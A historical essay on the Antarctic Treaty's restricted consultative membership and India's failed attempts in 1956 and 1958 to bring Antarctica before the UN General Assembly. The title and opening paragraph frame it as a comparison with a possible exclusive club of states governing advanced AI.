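# Challenges at the United Nations to the Antarctic Treaty's limited membership, and what they suggest about an AI governance club

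## How Antarctica is governed and how a matter reaches the UN agenda

Antarctica is the only continent with no native population and no generally accepted sovereign. Since 1961 a small group of states has governed it under the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in Washington on 1 December 1959. Any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, but only the twelve signatories and states that do substantial research on the continent have a vote. Governments outside that group have tried to put Antarctica on the agenda of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. India tried in 1956 and 1958, and Malaysia succeeded in 1983 with an item that remained on the agenda until 2005. They objected that a few capable states were making the rules for a place that concerned everyone. Other states could make much the same complaint about an agreement on advanced artificial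 intelligence among the few states able to build it.

### The claims and the treaty of 1959

Seven states claim territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Their claims cover about 85 percent of the continent, according to Hayashi's *The Antarctica Question in the United Nations* (1986). The claimants rely on discovery, occupation and administrative acts, on proximity, and on the "sector principle", which extends a claim in a wedge from the coast to the South Pole. Chile and Argentina also cite a papal bull of 1493 and the Treaty of Tordesillas. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate recounted this history at the opening of the 1983 debate (UN General Assembly, *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting*, 1983). The claimants other than Argentina and Chile recognize one another's claims. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the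 Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land that points towards South America. In 1947 and 1953, Britain invited Argentina and Chile to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Both refused, saying their sovereignty was too clear for any third party to judge.

The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognized no other country's, but each reserved the right to make one later based on its past activity in Antarctica. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020), the United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim".

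The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of coordinated research, led these governments to an agreement. The seven claimants worked together in Antarctica with Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States, despite their disputes over who owned it. All twelve wanted this cooperation to last, but they had a more pressing reason to settle matters because the Soviet Union declined to leave its stations when the programme ended. The United States invited the other eleven to a conference in Washington. The resulting treaty came into force on 23 June 1961 and covers the area south of 60 degrees south latitude, but it does not affect states' existing rights on the high seas there.

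Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but allows soldiers and military equipment to support science. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. To check compliance, Article VII lets observers enter any station at any time, inspect its equipment, and examine ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Only states with a vote may appoint these observers, but parties without a vote must also open their stations to them.

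Article IV leaves every government's position on territorial claims where it stood. Under *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), as published by the United Nations, a claimant does not give up its claim by signing, the two superpowers keep whatever basis of claim they have, and a state that recognizes no claims need not start doing so. Nothing done in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can create, support or weaken a claim, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Argentina can therefore run a base on land that Britain also claims without affecting either country's legal claim. These terms last as long as the treaty, which has no expiry date.

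The Antarctic Treaty does not cover mining, a gap that became more important once governments began to think about Antarctic minerals. The Antarctic Treaty System consists of the treaty, the decisions made at its parties' meetings, and later agreements on seals, marine life and environmental protection.

### Who may join and who may vote

Article XIII opens the treaty to every member of the United Nations. Other states need an invitation, which all the voting parties must approve. The right to vote comes from Article IX, which sets up regular meetings where governments exchange information and recommend measures. Pannatier (1994) points out in *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* that the twelve signatories have a permanent right to take part, whatever they do in Antarctica. A state that joins later has the right only "during such time as" it demonstrates its interest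 "by conducting substantial scientific research activity there". Members with a vote are called consultative parties, and the rest are non-consultative parties, which are bound by the treaty but cannot vote.

The reasoning behind the distinction was that those who did the work knew the place. *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, an editorial in *Antarctic Science*, says the twelve assumed, "not unreasonably", that they were best able to manage the continent's affairs, since most of the world had shown little interest in it. The later disputes at the UN were about whether that assumption could justify keeping the vote from everyone else.

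Consultative parties decide by consensus, and binding rules need their agreement twice. Delegates first agree on a measure at a meeting, and it takes effect only after the government of every consultative party entitled to attend has approved it. Approval can be very slow. *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, from a US State Department handbook, reproduces a 2001 resolution in which the parties admitted that no recommendation adopted after their 1981 meeting had yet received every approval it needed. Since 1995 they have reserved the two-step procedure for texts meant to be legally binding, which they call measures. Decisions on internal organization can take effect at once, and the parties use resolutions to urge action without requiring it.

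A UN member with no polar history that wants a say in governing Antarctica can join the Antarctic Treaty. Once its parliament approves the treaty, its government deposits an instrument of accession with the United States, which keeps the treaty's official records. The treaty takes effect for the new party that day, and no existing party can object. The new party must give advance notice of its expeditions, keep them peaceful and accept inspection. Before 1983, its delegates could not have attended the consultative meetings. Now they are invited and can join the discussion, but they cannot take part in decisions.

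To become a consultative party, a state must conduct substantial scientific research in Antarctica. Article IX gives a scientific station and a scientific expedition as examples but does not define "substantial". Pannatier found that the consultative parties long expected a permanent station and did not accept joint expeditions with other countries as enough. A station is expensive for a poor country, and the parties sometimes relaxed the requirement when it suited them politically. Guidelines adopted in 2017 added scientific output, such as papers in peer-reviewed journals, to the criteria. In lecture slides, Shibata (2024), of Kobe University, asks whether this is a "major deviation" from the treaty, which refers to research activity in Antarctica itself.

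The state must also ratify the treaty's environmental protocol, in force since 1998, and applicants have customarily declared that they intend to approve the recommendations adopted before they arrived. The state then notifies the United States that it considers itself entitled to a vote, and includes an account of its past, current and planned research. The consultative parties set the rest of the procedure in 1977, when Poland became the first state to apply. The United States circulates the file, the parties examine it, and within twelve months they hold a special meeting to decide whether to "acknowledge" that the applicant has met the test. The state gains a vote only if all of them agree. At the Hiroshima meeting of May 2026, the parties failed to approve Canada, Belarus and Türkiye, as Jiji Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*.

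Article IX says that a state doing substantial research "shall be entitled" to take part in the treaty's meetings, but it contains no admission procedure. Read literally, it would let a qualified state attend the next meeting without anyone's approval. Shibata treats the entitlement as a legal right that depends only on the science. The lawyer Arthur Watts, whom Pannatier quotes, thought it inappropriate for each applicant to judge its own research, as the literal reading would allow. He thought it equally inappropriate for the existing members to invent a procedure that might restrict a right the treaty confers. They did invent one, and Pannatier concludes that they decide case by case whom to let into their "club". Shibata's reading fits the wording better, but an applicant that cannot persuade every consultative party is not admitted, so it cannot insist on that reading at the meetings.

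The treaty now has 58 parties. The list of *Parties* kept by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty shows 29 consultative parties, which have a vote, and 29 non-consultative parties. The consultative parties are the twelve signatories and seventeen states that joined later. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the same total as of April 2026 in *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026). The other 135 of the UN's 193 members have not joined.

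### Trusteeship and common heritage

Critics of this arrangement needed something to put in its place, and they drew on two ideas that the UN had already applied elsewhere.

Under the trusteeship system, created by the UN Charter of 1945, one or more states administer a territory they do not own, on terms the UN has approved, and report to the UN on their progress. The system was designed to bring peoples not yet governing themselves, mostly in former colonies of the powers defeated in the two world wars, to self-government or independence. The last of the eleven trust territories, Palau, became independent in 1994. Trusteeship was always an awkward fit for Antarctica, which has no people to prepare for independence, but it appealed because it separated administering a place from owning it. The idea did not come only from outsiders. The United States suggested a trusteeship or a condominium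 (joint rule by several states) in 1948, and the New Zealand politician Walter Nash proposed a form of UN trusteeship in 1956.

The common heritage of mankind is a more ambitious principle. An area under it belongs to no state, and all states manage it jointly and share what it yields. The UN applied the principle to the deep seabed in a declaration of 1970, and the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 turned it into detailed rules. Under the convention no state may claim any part of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Rights to the minerals there belong to mankind as a whole, and a new body, the International Seabed Authority, acts on mankind's behalf. A company that wants to mine needs a contract with the Authority, which is to share the financial benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. As first drafted, the rules also required an applicant to hand over data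 on two sites of similar value, so that the Authority could keep one for its own mining arm or for developing countries. (An agreement of 1994 softened some of the terms that industrial states disliked most.)

The seabed regime mattered to the Antarctic debate because of its membership rule. Every party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea belongs to the International Seabed Authority and has one vote in its assembly, whether or not it could afford to send a ship to the mining grounds. By contrast, the Antarctic Treaty requires a state to be active on the continent before it can vote on what happens there. Nobody had a long-standing territorial claim to the deep ocean floor when the UN declared it common heritage, and this difference from Antarctica helped the claimant states.

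### From a proposal to a resolution

A government that wants the General Assembly to discuss a matter writes to the Secretary-General to request a new item on the agenda of the coming session, and attaches a memorandum explaining why. The request goes first to the General Committee, a steering group made up of the Assembly's president, its vice-presidents and the chairs of its main committees. The General Committee recommends whether the Assembly should take the item and which committee should consider it, but is not supposed to debate the substance.

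The full Assembly then decides whether to put the item on its agenda, by a simple majority if there is a vote. Diplomats call this decision inscription, and for Antarctica it was the hardest step. A state that expects to lose can withdraw its request before the Assembly adopts the agenda, as Hayashi records India doing in both 1956 and 1958. Opponents who expect to lose can decline to take part in the decision. The consultative parties on the General Committee did this in 1983, so the committee recommended Malaysia's item without a vote.

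Once items are on the agenda, the Assembly sends most of them to one of its main committees, on which every member state sits. Antarctica went to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. In committee, delegations give speeches, negotiate a draft resolution and adopt it by vote or general agreement. The draft then returns to the full Assembly for final adoption. In 1983 the process took about four months, from the formal request on 11 August to the Assembly's resolution on 15 December.

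The resolution that ends this process does not bind states. Under the Charter, the General Assembly can discuss and recommend, but it can make binding decisions only on the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. No majority in the Assembly could have amended the Antarctic Treaty either, because Article XII requires every consultative party to agree to an amendment. From 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force, any consultative party could request a review conference, but the conference could only propose changes, which all the consultative parties would still have to ratify. The Assembly could, however, instruct the Secretary-General to prepare a study, ask governments for their views and put the item on the next year's agenda, and it did all three in its first resolution on Antarctica.

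## India's 1956 proposal and the states that stopped it

In February 1956, India became the first government to ask the General Assembly to take up Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty and its group of voting parties did not yet exist, and India had no claim, station or history on the continent. India withdrew its proposal before any debate, but by then the claimant states had learned to work together to keep Antarctica out of the UN, even though three of them were in open dispute with one another.

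### A request without an explanation

On 17 February 1956 Arthur Lall, India's permanent representative at the UN, asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to place "The Question of Antarctica" on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's next session. The UN issued the one-page request four days later (United Nations, *Letters dated 17 February 1956 addressed to the Secretary-General*, 1956). Lall attached no explanatory memorandum, so other governments had to guess what India wanted.

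Many of them guessed that India had trusteeship in mind, because hints of it soon reached the press. By 24 February Chile's foreign minister had rejected the idea and told his diplomats at the UN and in New Delhi to do the same. Indian officials followed the reaction through a digest of Chilean newspapers sent from Buenos Aires, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Message from Buenos Aires to Ministry of External Affairs, External Publicity Division* (1956).

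On 1 March the foreign secretary in New Delhi sent Indian embassies a secret telegram on how to answer host governments that asked about the proposal. He acknowledged "considerable feeling and some bewilderment in some countries" and singled out New Zealand as greatly concerned. The telegram, available in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Telegram, from Foreign Secretary to Indian Embassies, 'The Question of Antarctica'* (1956), is conciliatory throughout. He wrote that India was asking only for a place on the provisional agenda, would consult the interested states before going further, and did not want to censure anyone or back a rival claim. He did not use the word "trusteeship" and came closest to it when he warned against letting matters drift "without some general international guidance".

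The telegram also shows how new the subject was to Indian officials. The foreign secretary left France and Norway, which both claimed territory, off his list of directly interested countries. He credited UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, with the coming expedition, although the International Council of Scientific Unions had launched the International Geophysical Year.

India took another seven months to explain its proposal in full. On 12 September it renamed the item "Peaceful Utilization of Antarctica", which moved attention from who owned the continent to what states did there. In its explanatory memorandum of 16 October, India called on all nations to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes and not to carry their existing tensions there. It also stressed the continent's influence on the world's climate.

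The Assembly's session opened late, on 12 November. Two days later V. K. Krishna Menon, who led the Indian delegation and was close to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, withdrew the item in the General Committee. India said it did this to avoid adding to the controversies over Antarctica.

### Bombs, the monsoon and the Cold War

India's most urgent concern was nuclear testing. The foreign secretary told his embassies that war in Antarctica would be disastrous in the atomic age, and that even experiments there might damage the world's climate. *Cold Calculations*, Ryan Musto's history of how Antarctica became free of nuclear weapons, identifies India as the first country to propose a ban on nuclear explosions there. Nobody had carried out or planned a test on the continent, but Indian officials inferred the danger from the scale of preparations for the Geophysical Year, which they thought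 suggested military interest. They particularly feared that explosions could dislodge the polar ice cap and alter weather patterns enough to stop the monsoon, the seasonal rains on which Indian farming depends.

People outside India had similar fears. In 1954 Walter Sullivan, the science editor of the *New York Times*, had argued for testing in Antarctica, partly because the Soviet Union might be unable to detect explosions there. A Soviet newspaper suggested in February 1955 that the United States intended to test there, and by March many people in Santiago believed that the Americans had built a bomb too powerful to try anywhere else. A retired Chilean colonel predicted hurricanes and tidal waves. Newspapers in Argentina and Brazil carried similar rumours, so some of the fears behind India's proposal were already common in the countries that would lead the campaign against it.

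American officials thought the environmental argument "not supported by any known scientific evidence", according to Musto, and the British dismissed it too. They had the stronger argument about the ice cap. The United Nations' *Question of Antarctica* (1984), a study by the Secretary-General, puts the continent's area at about 13.9 million square kilometres. Ice covers 98 percent of it to an average depth of 2,160 metres. Melting that much ice would take the energy of roughly two billion one-megaton bombs. Yet John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, raised the same worry in 1958, when he told the British foreign secretary that thermonuclear explosions might melt the Antarctic ice and raise the sea by twenty to thirty feet. Radioactive fallout was a more realistic danger and harder for the sceptics to dismiss. In 1959 Australia's delegates argued that southerly winds would quickly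 carry it over their cities.

The second concern was the Cold War. A Soviet expedition had landed in Antarctica on 5 January 1956, and on 14 February its leader, Mikhail Somov, raised the Soviet flag there. Somov had also said that all interested countries should discuss the territorial arrangements. Lall's letter came three days after the flag-raising, and some opponents concluded that India was acting for Moscow. Indian officials said they thought rivalry between the blocs was about to reach the last continent without it, and they wanted a discussion before it did. American officials found this believable, and a 1957 State Department study attributed India's interest largely to fear of East–West tension and nuclear tests in Antarctica.

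Nehru, who was his own foreign minister, had called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954 and helped lead the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states. A proposal to keep nuclear weapons and rival blocs out of Antarctica suited his policy of non-alignment. It also had an anti-colonial side, since Britain, Australia and New Zealand held claims that had grown out of the British Empire, but India made very little of this. Its diplomats later acknowledged that several states claimed sovereignty by discovery, occupation or proximity, and assured them that the move was "in no way against their interest". India wanted a say in how states used Antarctica and left aside the question of who owned it, but the claimants did not believe that the two issues could be separated.

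### The objections

Chile's government called the proposal inadmissible because it would have the UN discuss territory under Chile's "unquestionable sovereignty". *El Mercurio*, a leading Santiago newspaper, argued that any member could propose an item, but that Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the organization from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

That argument treats the matter as domestic, which it was only if the land was Chilean, and Britain and Argentina both claimed parts of the same sector. In 1955 Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice without waiting for Argentina and Chile to agree. The Court removed the cases from its list on 16 March 1956, a month after Lall's letter, because neither country had accepted its jurisdiction. Such a recent dispute also makes it hard to accept *El Mercurio*'s claim that Antarctica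 held no serious danger of conflict.

The Chilean editors had a stronger argument when they used anti-colonialism against India. India was demanding Goa from Portugal and had recently taken over the French settlement of Pondicherry. The editors asked what India would have said if Chile had proposed placing those territories under UN trusteeship. India had never suggested international administration for land it wanted itself. The comparison is imperfect because Goa, unlike Antarctica, had inhabitants with wishes of their own, but it weakened India's claim to be acting on principle.

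British officials objected to trusteeship for a different reason. They said the system existed to protect a territory's inhabitants, and Antarctica had none. This was a fair practical point, but the objection fails legally. Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*, sent American planners a State Department study of the question. The department's lawyers found nothing in the Charter that excluded uninhabited areas, and thought the system's first aim, furthering international peace and security, would be enough to justify a trusteeship over one.

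The claimants had a much better legal defence because nobody could impose trusteeship on them. According to the study that Boggs circulated, the "states directly concerned" must agree to the terms, and the Assembly must then approve them by a two-thirds vote. The UN had never settled who counts as directly concerned, and the Soviet Union would certainly have wanted to be included. The agreement also names the administrator, so the claimants could have refused trusteeship, or accepted it and appointed themselves. An Assembly debate could not take Antarctica from them, but it could establish that their sovereignty was a proper subject for other governments to discuss.

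In early March, Castiñeiras, the Argentine undersecretary handling the matter, told the Indian embassy in Buenos Aires that debates often lead to decisions, and that the trouble would start there. He also worried because, in Argentina's experience, any international discussion of the region drew in the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas and claims from Britain. The embassy's report, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Telegram from Indian Embassy in Argentina on Antarctica Issue* (1956), records a promise that Argentina's delegates would see India's memorandum and that India would consult them on its next steps, but Castiñeiras remained unconvinced.

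He was right that discussion could have practical effects, though not only the ones he feared. Under a draft policy that American planners considered in 1957, the United States would hold back its own territorial claim until the Geophysical Year was over, but be ready to announce it at once if UN action on Antarctica appeared imminent. A debate meant to calm the rivalry might therefore have set off a new round of claims.

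### Argentina and Chile in front, Britain behind

The Commonwealth governments with Antarctic interests asked India to withdraw its proposal, and India refused. Britain then stayed in the background and let Argentina and Chile lead the opposition. Britain had a great deal to defend in Antarctica, but a campaign run from London would have looked like an empire protecting its territory from a former colony.

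Howkins (2008), in *Defending polar empire*, describes the result as an "uneasy alliance" between the British Commonwealth and Latin America. The sources he lists include a Spanish-language newspaper story from April 1956 whose headline described Chile and Argentina as on a war footing against the English. Britain, Chile and Argentina nevertheless agreed that the Assembly should not discuss Antarctica, and none of them had to concede anything to the others, since each could still insist that the land was its own.

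Argentina also had domestic reasons to block the debate. The government that had replaced Juan Perón in 1955 was preoccupied with its own stability and wanted economic help from richer countries, including Britain. It also could not risk looking weak on Antarctica, because Perón had stirred up national feeling over the claim and his supporters would exploit any retreat. The Indian embassy concluded that Argentina would "prefer let sleeping dogs lie". Blocking the debate let the new government stand firm on sovereignty without quarrelling with Britain. Castiñeiras told the Indians that relations with Britain were now good and that the two countries would settle their differences in time.

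Chile did much of the lobbying. After India changed the item's title in September, the Latin American delegations met under the Ecuadorian ambassador, José Vicente Trujillo. Óscar Pinochet, a Chilean diplomat who specialized in Antarctica, told them that the South American sector lay inside the security zone of the Rio Treaty, the 1947 defence pact of the Americas. His argument turned a dispute that concerned two of them into a matter of regional defence, and all twenty Latin American states agreed to vote against India. Chile's ambassador at the UN, Rudecindo Ortega, raised the matter with Hammarskjöld, and its ambassador in New Delhi, Miguel Serrano, raised it with Nehru. Trujillo, who had met Lall several times, told reporters he was confident that the Assembly would never discuss the item.

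The United States was harder to recruit. Musto found that American officials disliked India's proposal because it could restrict what the United States did in Antarctica, harm allies with claims there, and set a precedent for disputed territories elsewhere. They also feared that if they took a position against the Argentine and Chilean claims, the whole Latin American bloc would turn against later American initiatives. But voting against a proposal for peaceful use would "lend credence to the Indian concern" that Washington was keeping Antarctica in reserve for nuclear tests.

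American diplomats tried to avoid the problem by privately assuring India that they had no plans to test in Antarctica at "present". They emphasized that word themselves, and recognized that the assurance was unlikely to satisfy anyone. The United States hesitated for most of the year, then joined the opposition to India's proposal on 5 November under pressure from the Latin Americans.

### Counting the votes

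A simple majority was enough to settle the agenda, so the outcome depended on how many members there were and which of them India's opponents could persuade to vote with them.

The UN had 79 members when Menon withdrew the item on 14 November 1956. Sixteen countries had joined in December 1955, raising the total from 60 to 76. The United Nations' *Member States* shows that Sudan and Tunisia joined on 12 November 1956, and Morocco joined the same day. Japan, the only other country the United Nations records as joining that year, followed in December. The New Zealand newspaper the *Press* reported in *Japan's Entry To U.N* (1956) that Japan's admission would bring the membership to 80.

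The twenty Latin American states therefore made up about 25 percent of the Assembly. Some accounts of the episode put their share at more than a third, which is too high. It had been exactly a third before the admissions of December 1955. The difference matters because a bloc with more than a third of the votes can defeat, on its own, any proposal that needs a two-thirds majority. A bloc with a quarter of the votes needs many allies when a simple majority decides.

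If every member voted, India's opponents needed 40 votes to be sure of winning. The Latin American states and the five other claimants had 25 votes between them, and the United States and South Africa would have raised the total to 27. If the ten other NATO members in the UN had followed the United States and Britain, the total would have been 37. Taiwan's government, which then held China's seat, and two American allies in Asia, the Philippines and Thailand, would have brought it to 40.

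This vote never took place, and some of those governments might have abstained or sided with India, though abstentions would have lowered the number of votes needed. By this count, much depended on the United States. The opposition had a solid bloc of about 25 and a long list of possible supporters while Washington was undecided, and most of those supporters became probable once it committed.

A vote on China gives some idea of how much support India had. Within days of the withdrawal, India asked the Assembly to consider who should represent China. The Assembly decided against taking up the item by 47 votes to 24, with 8 abstentions, which accounts for all 79 members (United Nations, *Index to Proceedings*, 1958). China was a much sharper Cold War issue than Antarctica, so a vote on Antarctica would not have split in exactly the same way. But even if India had kept all 24 supporters and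 won over all eight abstainers, it would have needed eight more votes for a majority. Those would have had to come from the other side, which most Latin American states usually took on Cold War questions.

Trusteeship would have been even harder to achieve. It needed a two-thirds majority, or 53 votes in a full Assembly, so 27 votes could defeat it. The Latin American states and the other claimants had 25 between them and needed only two more.

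### Why India gave up

Dutt (1959), in *Telegram from Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to the India Embassy*, told the embassy in Buenos Aires that India had not pressed for a debate in 1956 because of resistance, "particularly from Latin American countries". The ambassador was to pass this on to Argentina and Chile, so Dutt had some reason to flatter them, but the voting arithmetic supports his explanation. Musto also attributes India's retreat to pressure from the states with claims.

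The expectation of defeat does not fully explain why India dropped the proposal when it did. A Santiago newspaper reported on 7 October that Chile's campaign had succeeded, yet India still submitted its memorandum on 16 October. Something must have persuaded Menon to stop between then and 14 November. In those four weeks, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt from 29 October, Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising at the beginning of November, and the Assembly held emergency sessions on both.

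On its own, the Suez crisis should have helped India. According to the United Nations, India was among the sponsors of a ceasefire resolution that the Assembly adopted by 59 votes to 5, and of another calling for the withdrawal of forces, which passed by 65 to 1. An earlier American ceasefire resolution had also drawn only five votes against, four of them from Britain, France, Australia and New Zealand, all Antarctic claimants. Britain had rarely been so isolated, and the United States had led the vote against it. The United States changed its position on Antarctica that same week, so loyalty to Britain is unlikely to have been the reason. A better explanation is that the United States needed Latin American votes on many other issues.

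India abstained on the resolution condemning the Soviet intervention in Hungary and voted against one that demanded the withdrawal of Soviet troops. Nehru later acknowledged that most Hungarians had wanted a change of government and that Soviet forces had suppressed them, but by then India's reputation had suffered. India had asked the world to keep Antarctica out of the Cold War, yet it appeared to excuse one side in that conflict. The votes also revived the charge that its Antarctic proposal served Soviet interests.

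Ortega's role as president of the emergency session on Suez also helped Chile. He presided because Chile had held the presidency at the previous regular session. The role made him prominent at a useful time, but gave him no control over the agenda from which Menon withdrew the Antarctic item.

The evidence suggests that India withdrew its proposal mainly because it was likely to lose. The Latin American bloc had made a victory doubtful by October, and the American decision of 5 November made it improbable. The crisis in Hungary weakened India's standing when it needed to win over undecided governments, and the two crises gave the Assembly more pressing matters to discuss. Menon could still have forced a vote, but withdrawing the proposal avoided a formal rejection and left India free to raise the subject again.

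Historians disagree more about India's motives than about its defeat. The hostile account, which relies heavily on Chilean newspapers and diplomatic reports, is that an inexperienced government meddled in a region it knew nothing about because it wanted prestige for itself and attention for Nehru, Menon and Lall. It may also have hoped to benefit from the quarrels among Britain, the United States and the South Americans. The charge of inexperience has some merit, since the bare letter of February, the hints about trusteeship and the change of title made India look as if it were working out its policy in public.

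The charge of bad faith is weaker. Chilean diplomats were reporting on a government they were trying to defeat, and some of their reports came from Canberra and repeated Australian suspicions. India's secret telegram gives the same reasons as its public memorandum: nuclear weapons, the climate and the Cold War. The foreign secretary wrote the telegram as a script for ambassadors, so it doesn't rule out other motives. But a government hoping to set the claimants against one another is unlikely to have promised to show Argentina its memorandum in advance.

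In Howkins's account, the opposition to India's proposal mattered more to Antarctic history than the proposal itself. Britain, Argentina and Chile found they could defend a common interest without settling who owned the Antarctic Peninsula, which set a precedent for the treaty of 1959. He also argues that Latin American resistance helped prevent an anti-imperial coalition from forming over Antarctica. Argentina and Chile resented British imperialism because Britain occupied land they considered theirs, but international control would also have deprived them of that land. India could not rally the formerly colonized world against the claimants when two of them were former colonies themselves and had eighteen neighbours voting with them.

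This explains events better than India's supposed ambitions do, since the result would have been much the same whatever Nehru's motives. It also explains why the matter did not end when Menon withdrew the proposal. India had lost a contest for votes, but it was still concerned about weapons and rivalry in Antarctica. In May 1957 American planners read in a draft circulated by Boggs that India might well raise the question again.

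## India's 1958 proposal and the conference of twelve

India raised the question again, but by then the United States was organizing a conference without India. In October 1957 American diplomats held secret talks on Antarctica with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The Americans had instructions to consider an international regime for nations with a "direct and substantial interest", including the Soviet Union, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). The United States wanted to prevent both a scramble for territory and a Soviet military foothold.

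On 24 March 1958 the State Department sent a note to the eleven other countries that would sign the Antarctic Treaty, proposing a conference to write it. President Eisenhower followed with a formal invitation in early May, and all eleven accepted. *Cold Calculations* recounts that the Americans justified their choice by saying these countries had been the most involved in the International Geophysical Year. Sixty-seven nations took part in that programme, but only the twelve had worked in Antarctica. The American test therefore equated interest in the continent with a record of activity there, and India had no such record.

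### How India heard of the conference

India learned of the American plan through Britain, a procedure that Dutt (1958) called "rather extraordinary" in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Note from the United States*. Writing on 4 May, he reasoned that Britain could not have passed on a copy without American knowledge or consent. He presumed that the United States did not want to recognize any Indian interest in Antarctica and so had used the Commonwealth connection to inform India without consulting it. He wanted the papers shown to the defence minister, Krishna Menon, who had withdrawn the Antarctic item in 1956 and still spoke for India at the UN.

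The Soviet government then asked informally what India would think if Moscow proposed inviting it to the conference. Dutt (1958) reported the question on 18 June in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Prime Minister Nehru*. In line with the wishes Menon had expressed two days earlier, Dutt proposed telling the UN Secretariat that India would put Antarctica on the Assembly's next agenda. He added that India "need not show any anxiety to participate in the limited conference" and could tell the Soviet government so.

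Dutt did not explain this choice. One likely reason is that entering as Moscow's nominee would have revived the suspicion of 1956 that India was acting for the Soviet Union. A seat would also have made it awkward for India to argue that no selected group should settle the matter. But India had only decided not to look anxious to attend. It had not refused, and it might well have accepted an invitation from the United States, which never sent one.

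### The memorandum of July 1958

On 15 July Arthur Lall, still India's permanent representative, asked the Secretary-General to place "The question of Antarctica" on the agenda of the session opening in September. He used the original title from February 1956 but this time attached an explanation.

Lall (1958), in *The Question of Antarctica*, began with reasons why the continent mattered to countries that had never sent a ship there. It covered about six million square miles, its mineral wealth was thought to be considerable, and its coastal waters held important food resources. The number of observation posts had more than doubled during the Geophysical Year. Scouting flights suggested that the interior was a dome of ice about 14,000 feet high, which sent out currents of cold air that affected weather worldwide. If the ice melted, Lall wrote, the sea would rise by more than a hundred feet.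 (Modern estimates are closer to 190.) The weather argument was important to India's case because India had sent no expeditions but depended on the monsoon, which gave it a reason to be heard.

India asked only that the Assembly call on all states to use Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes, and not to create or worsen world tensions there or bring existing ones to the continent. Lall described this as a "limited purpose" that governments could achieve without renouncing any rights or claims.

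Lall proposed that the Assembly ask states for a promise about how they used the continent, while claimants could keep their claims. His proposal retained nothing of trusteeship, as it included no administrator and no reports to the UN. India had given similar assurances through its embassies in 1956, while hints of trusteeship circulated in the press, but in 1958 it put the assurance into the request itself.

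Lall also left out nuclear explosions, India's most urgent concern two years earlier. He wrote only that nations needed assurance that no activity would "adversely affect climatic and other natural conditions". The passage about melting ice may have hinted at nuclear explosions, but a government could have accepted the whole text and still reserved the right to set off any it considered peaceful.

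India did not change its position on who should act. Lall ended by saying that the proposed action could "only be taken by the world community as a whole". He did not mention the American conference, but his statement implied that twelve governments had no right to settle the matter by themselves.

### A telegram with a doubtful date

Dutt put the objection more directly in his telegram to the Indian embassy in Buenos Aires. He argued that it was unreasonable to infer that only countries active in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year had a direct interest in the continent, and that a UN discussion would be more useful than one "limited only to 11 countries". He promised that India would keep the debate to research and similar matters and leave the claims alone. He admitted that India had "no precise plan for action at this stage".

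The Wilson Center's archive dates this telegram 14 July 1959, but its content fits July 1958 better. Dutt cited the 1956 attempt to show that India's proposal was not new, but did not mention one in 1958. He also listed Latin American acceptance of the US invitation among the developments that led India to want a debate. If he wrote in 1958, he was preparing the embassy for the request Lall made the next day.

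However, the transcript itself is dated 1959, and by then India had promised to raise the subject again that autumn. The date remains unsettled. If 1959 is correct, India was still planning a debate four weeks before Dutt advised against one.

### Withdrawal

The General Committee, which steers the Assembly's agenda, reached India's item on 17 September 1958. Menon withdrew the item before any other delegate had spoken on it. According to the United Nations' *Official Records* (1958), he said India was still convinced that the UN needed to discuss Antarctica, but that the agenda was heavy and the United States had called a conference of twelve nations, "not including India", on the same question. He thought it more appropriate to wait, and said India would reintroduce the item at the Assembly's fourteenth session, in 1959.

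The agenda was long, with 72 items before the committee. The conference, however, was an odd reason for withdrawing. India had known about it before asking for the item, and in his June note Dutt presented the UN debate as India's answer to it. By September all eleven governments had accepted the invitation and their diplomats were preparing for the conference in Washington. The Soviet Union, which might have supported India in the Assembly, now had its own seat at the conference to protect. Menon did not mention the risk of defeat, but the coalition that had stopped India in 1956 still had the same reasons to oppose a debate, and India had probably lost potential allies.

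Legal objections would probably not have kept the item off the agenda without enough votes behind them. At the September meeting, France invoked Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, the domestic jurisdiction clause that Chilean editors had cited in 1956, to oppose a debate on Algeria. South Africa used it against two other items. The committee recommended all three items anyway.

Menon's promise could still have caused trouble for the twelve, because their conference opened on 15 October 1959 and a new Indian item might have come before the Assembly while they were negotiating. India gave up that opportunity. On 11 August, in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Antarctica*, Dutt (1959) advised against proposing Antarctica "as a specific item". He wrote that Chile and Argentina were very sensitive about it and that India would "needlessly be antagonizing them". He was willing to put forward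 two other subjects, which he did not name, after consulting Menon.

The word "needlessly" suggests that Dutt no longer saw much to gain from a debate. With the conference two months away, a debate was unlikely to win India a seat, and it would have annoyed governments whose votes India might want on other issues. India did not submit the item again.

### The memorandum beside the treaty

Diplomats in Washington had spent more than a year preparing for the conference. Ten days before the conference opened, the *Press* (1959) reported that they had agreed on ten principles but had no draft treaty. The delegates finished the text on 1 December, and it contained much of what India had asked for.

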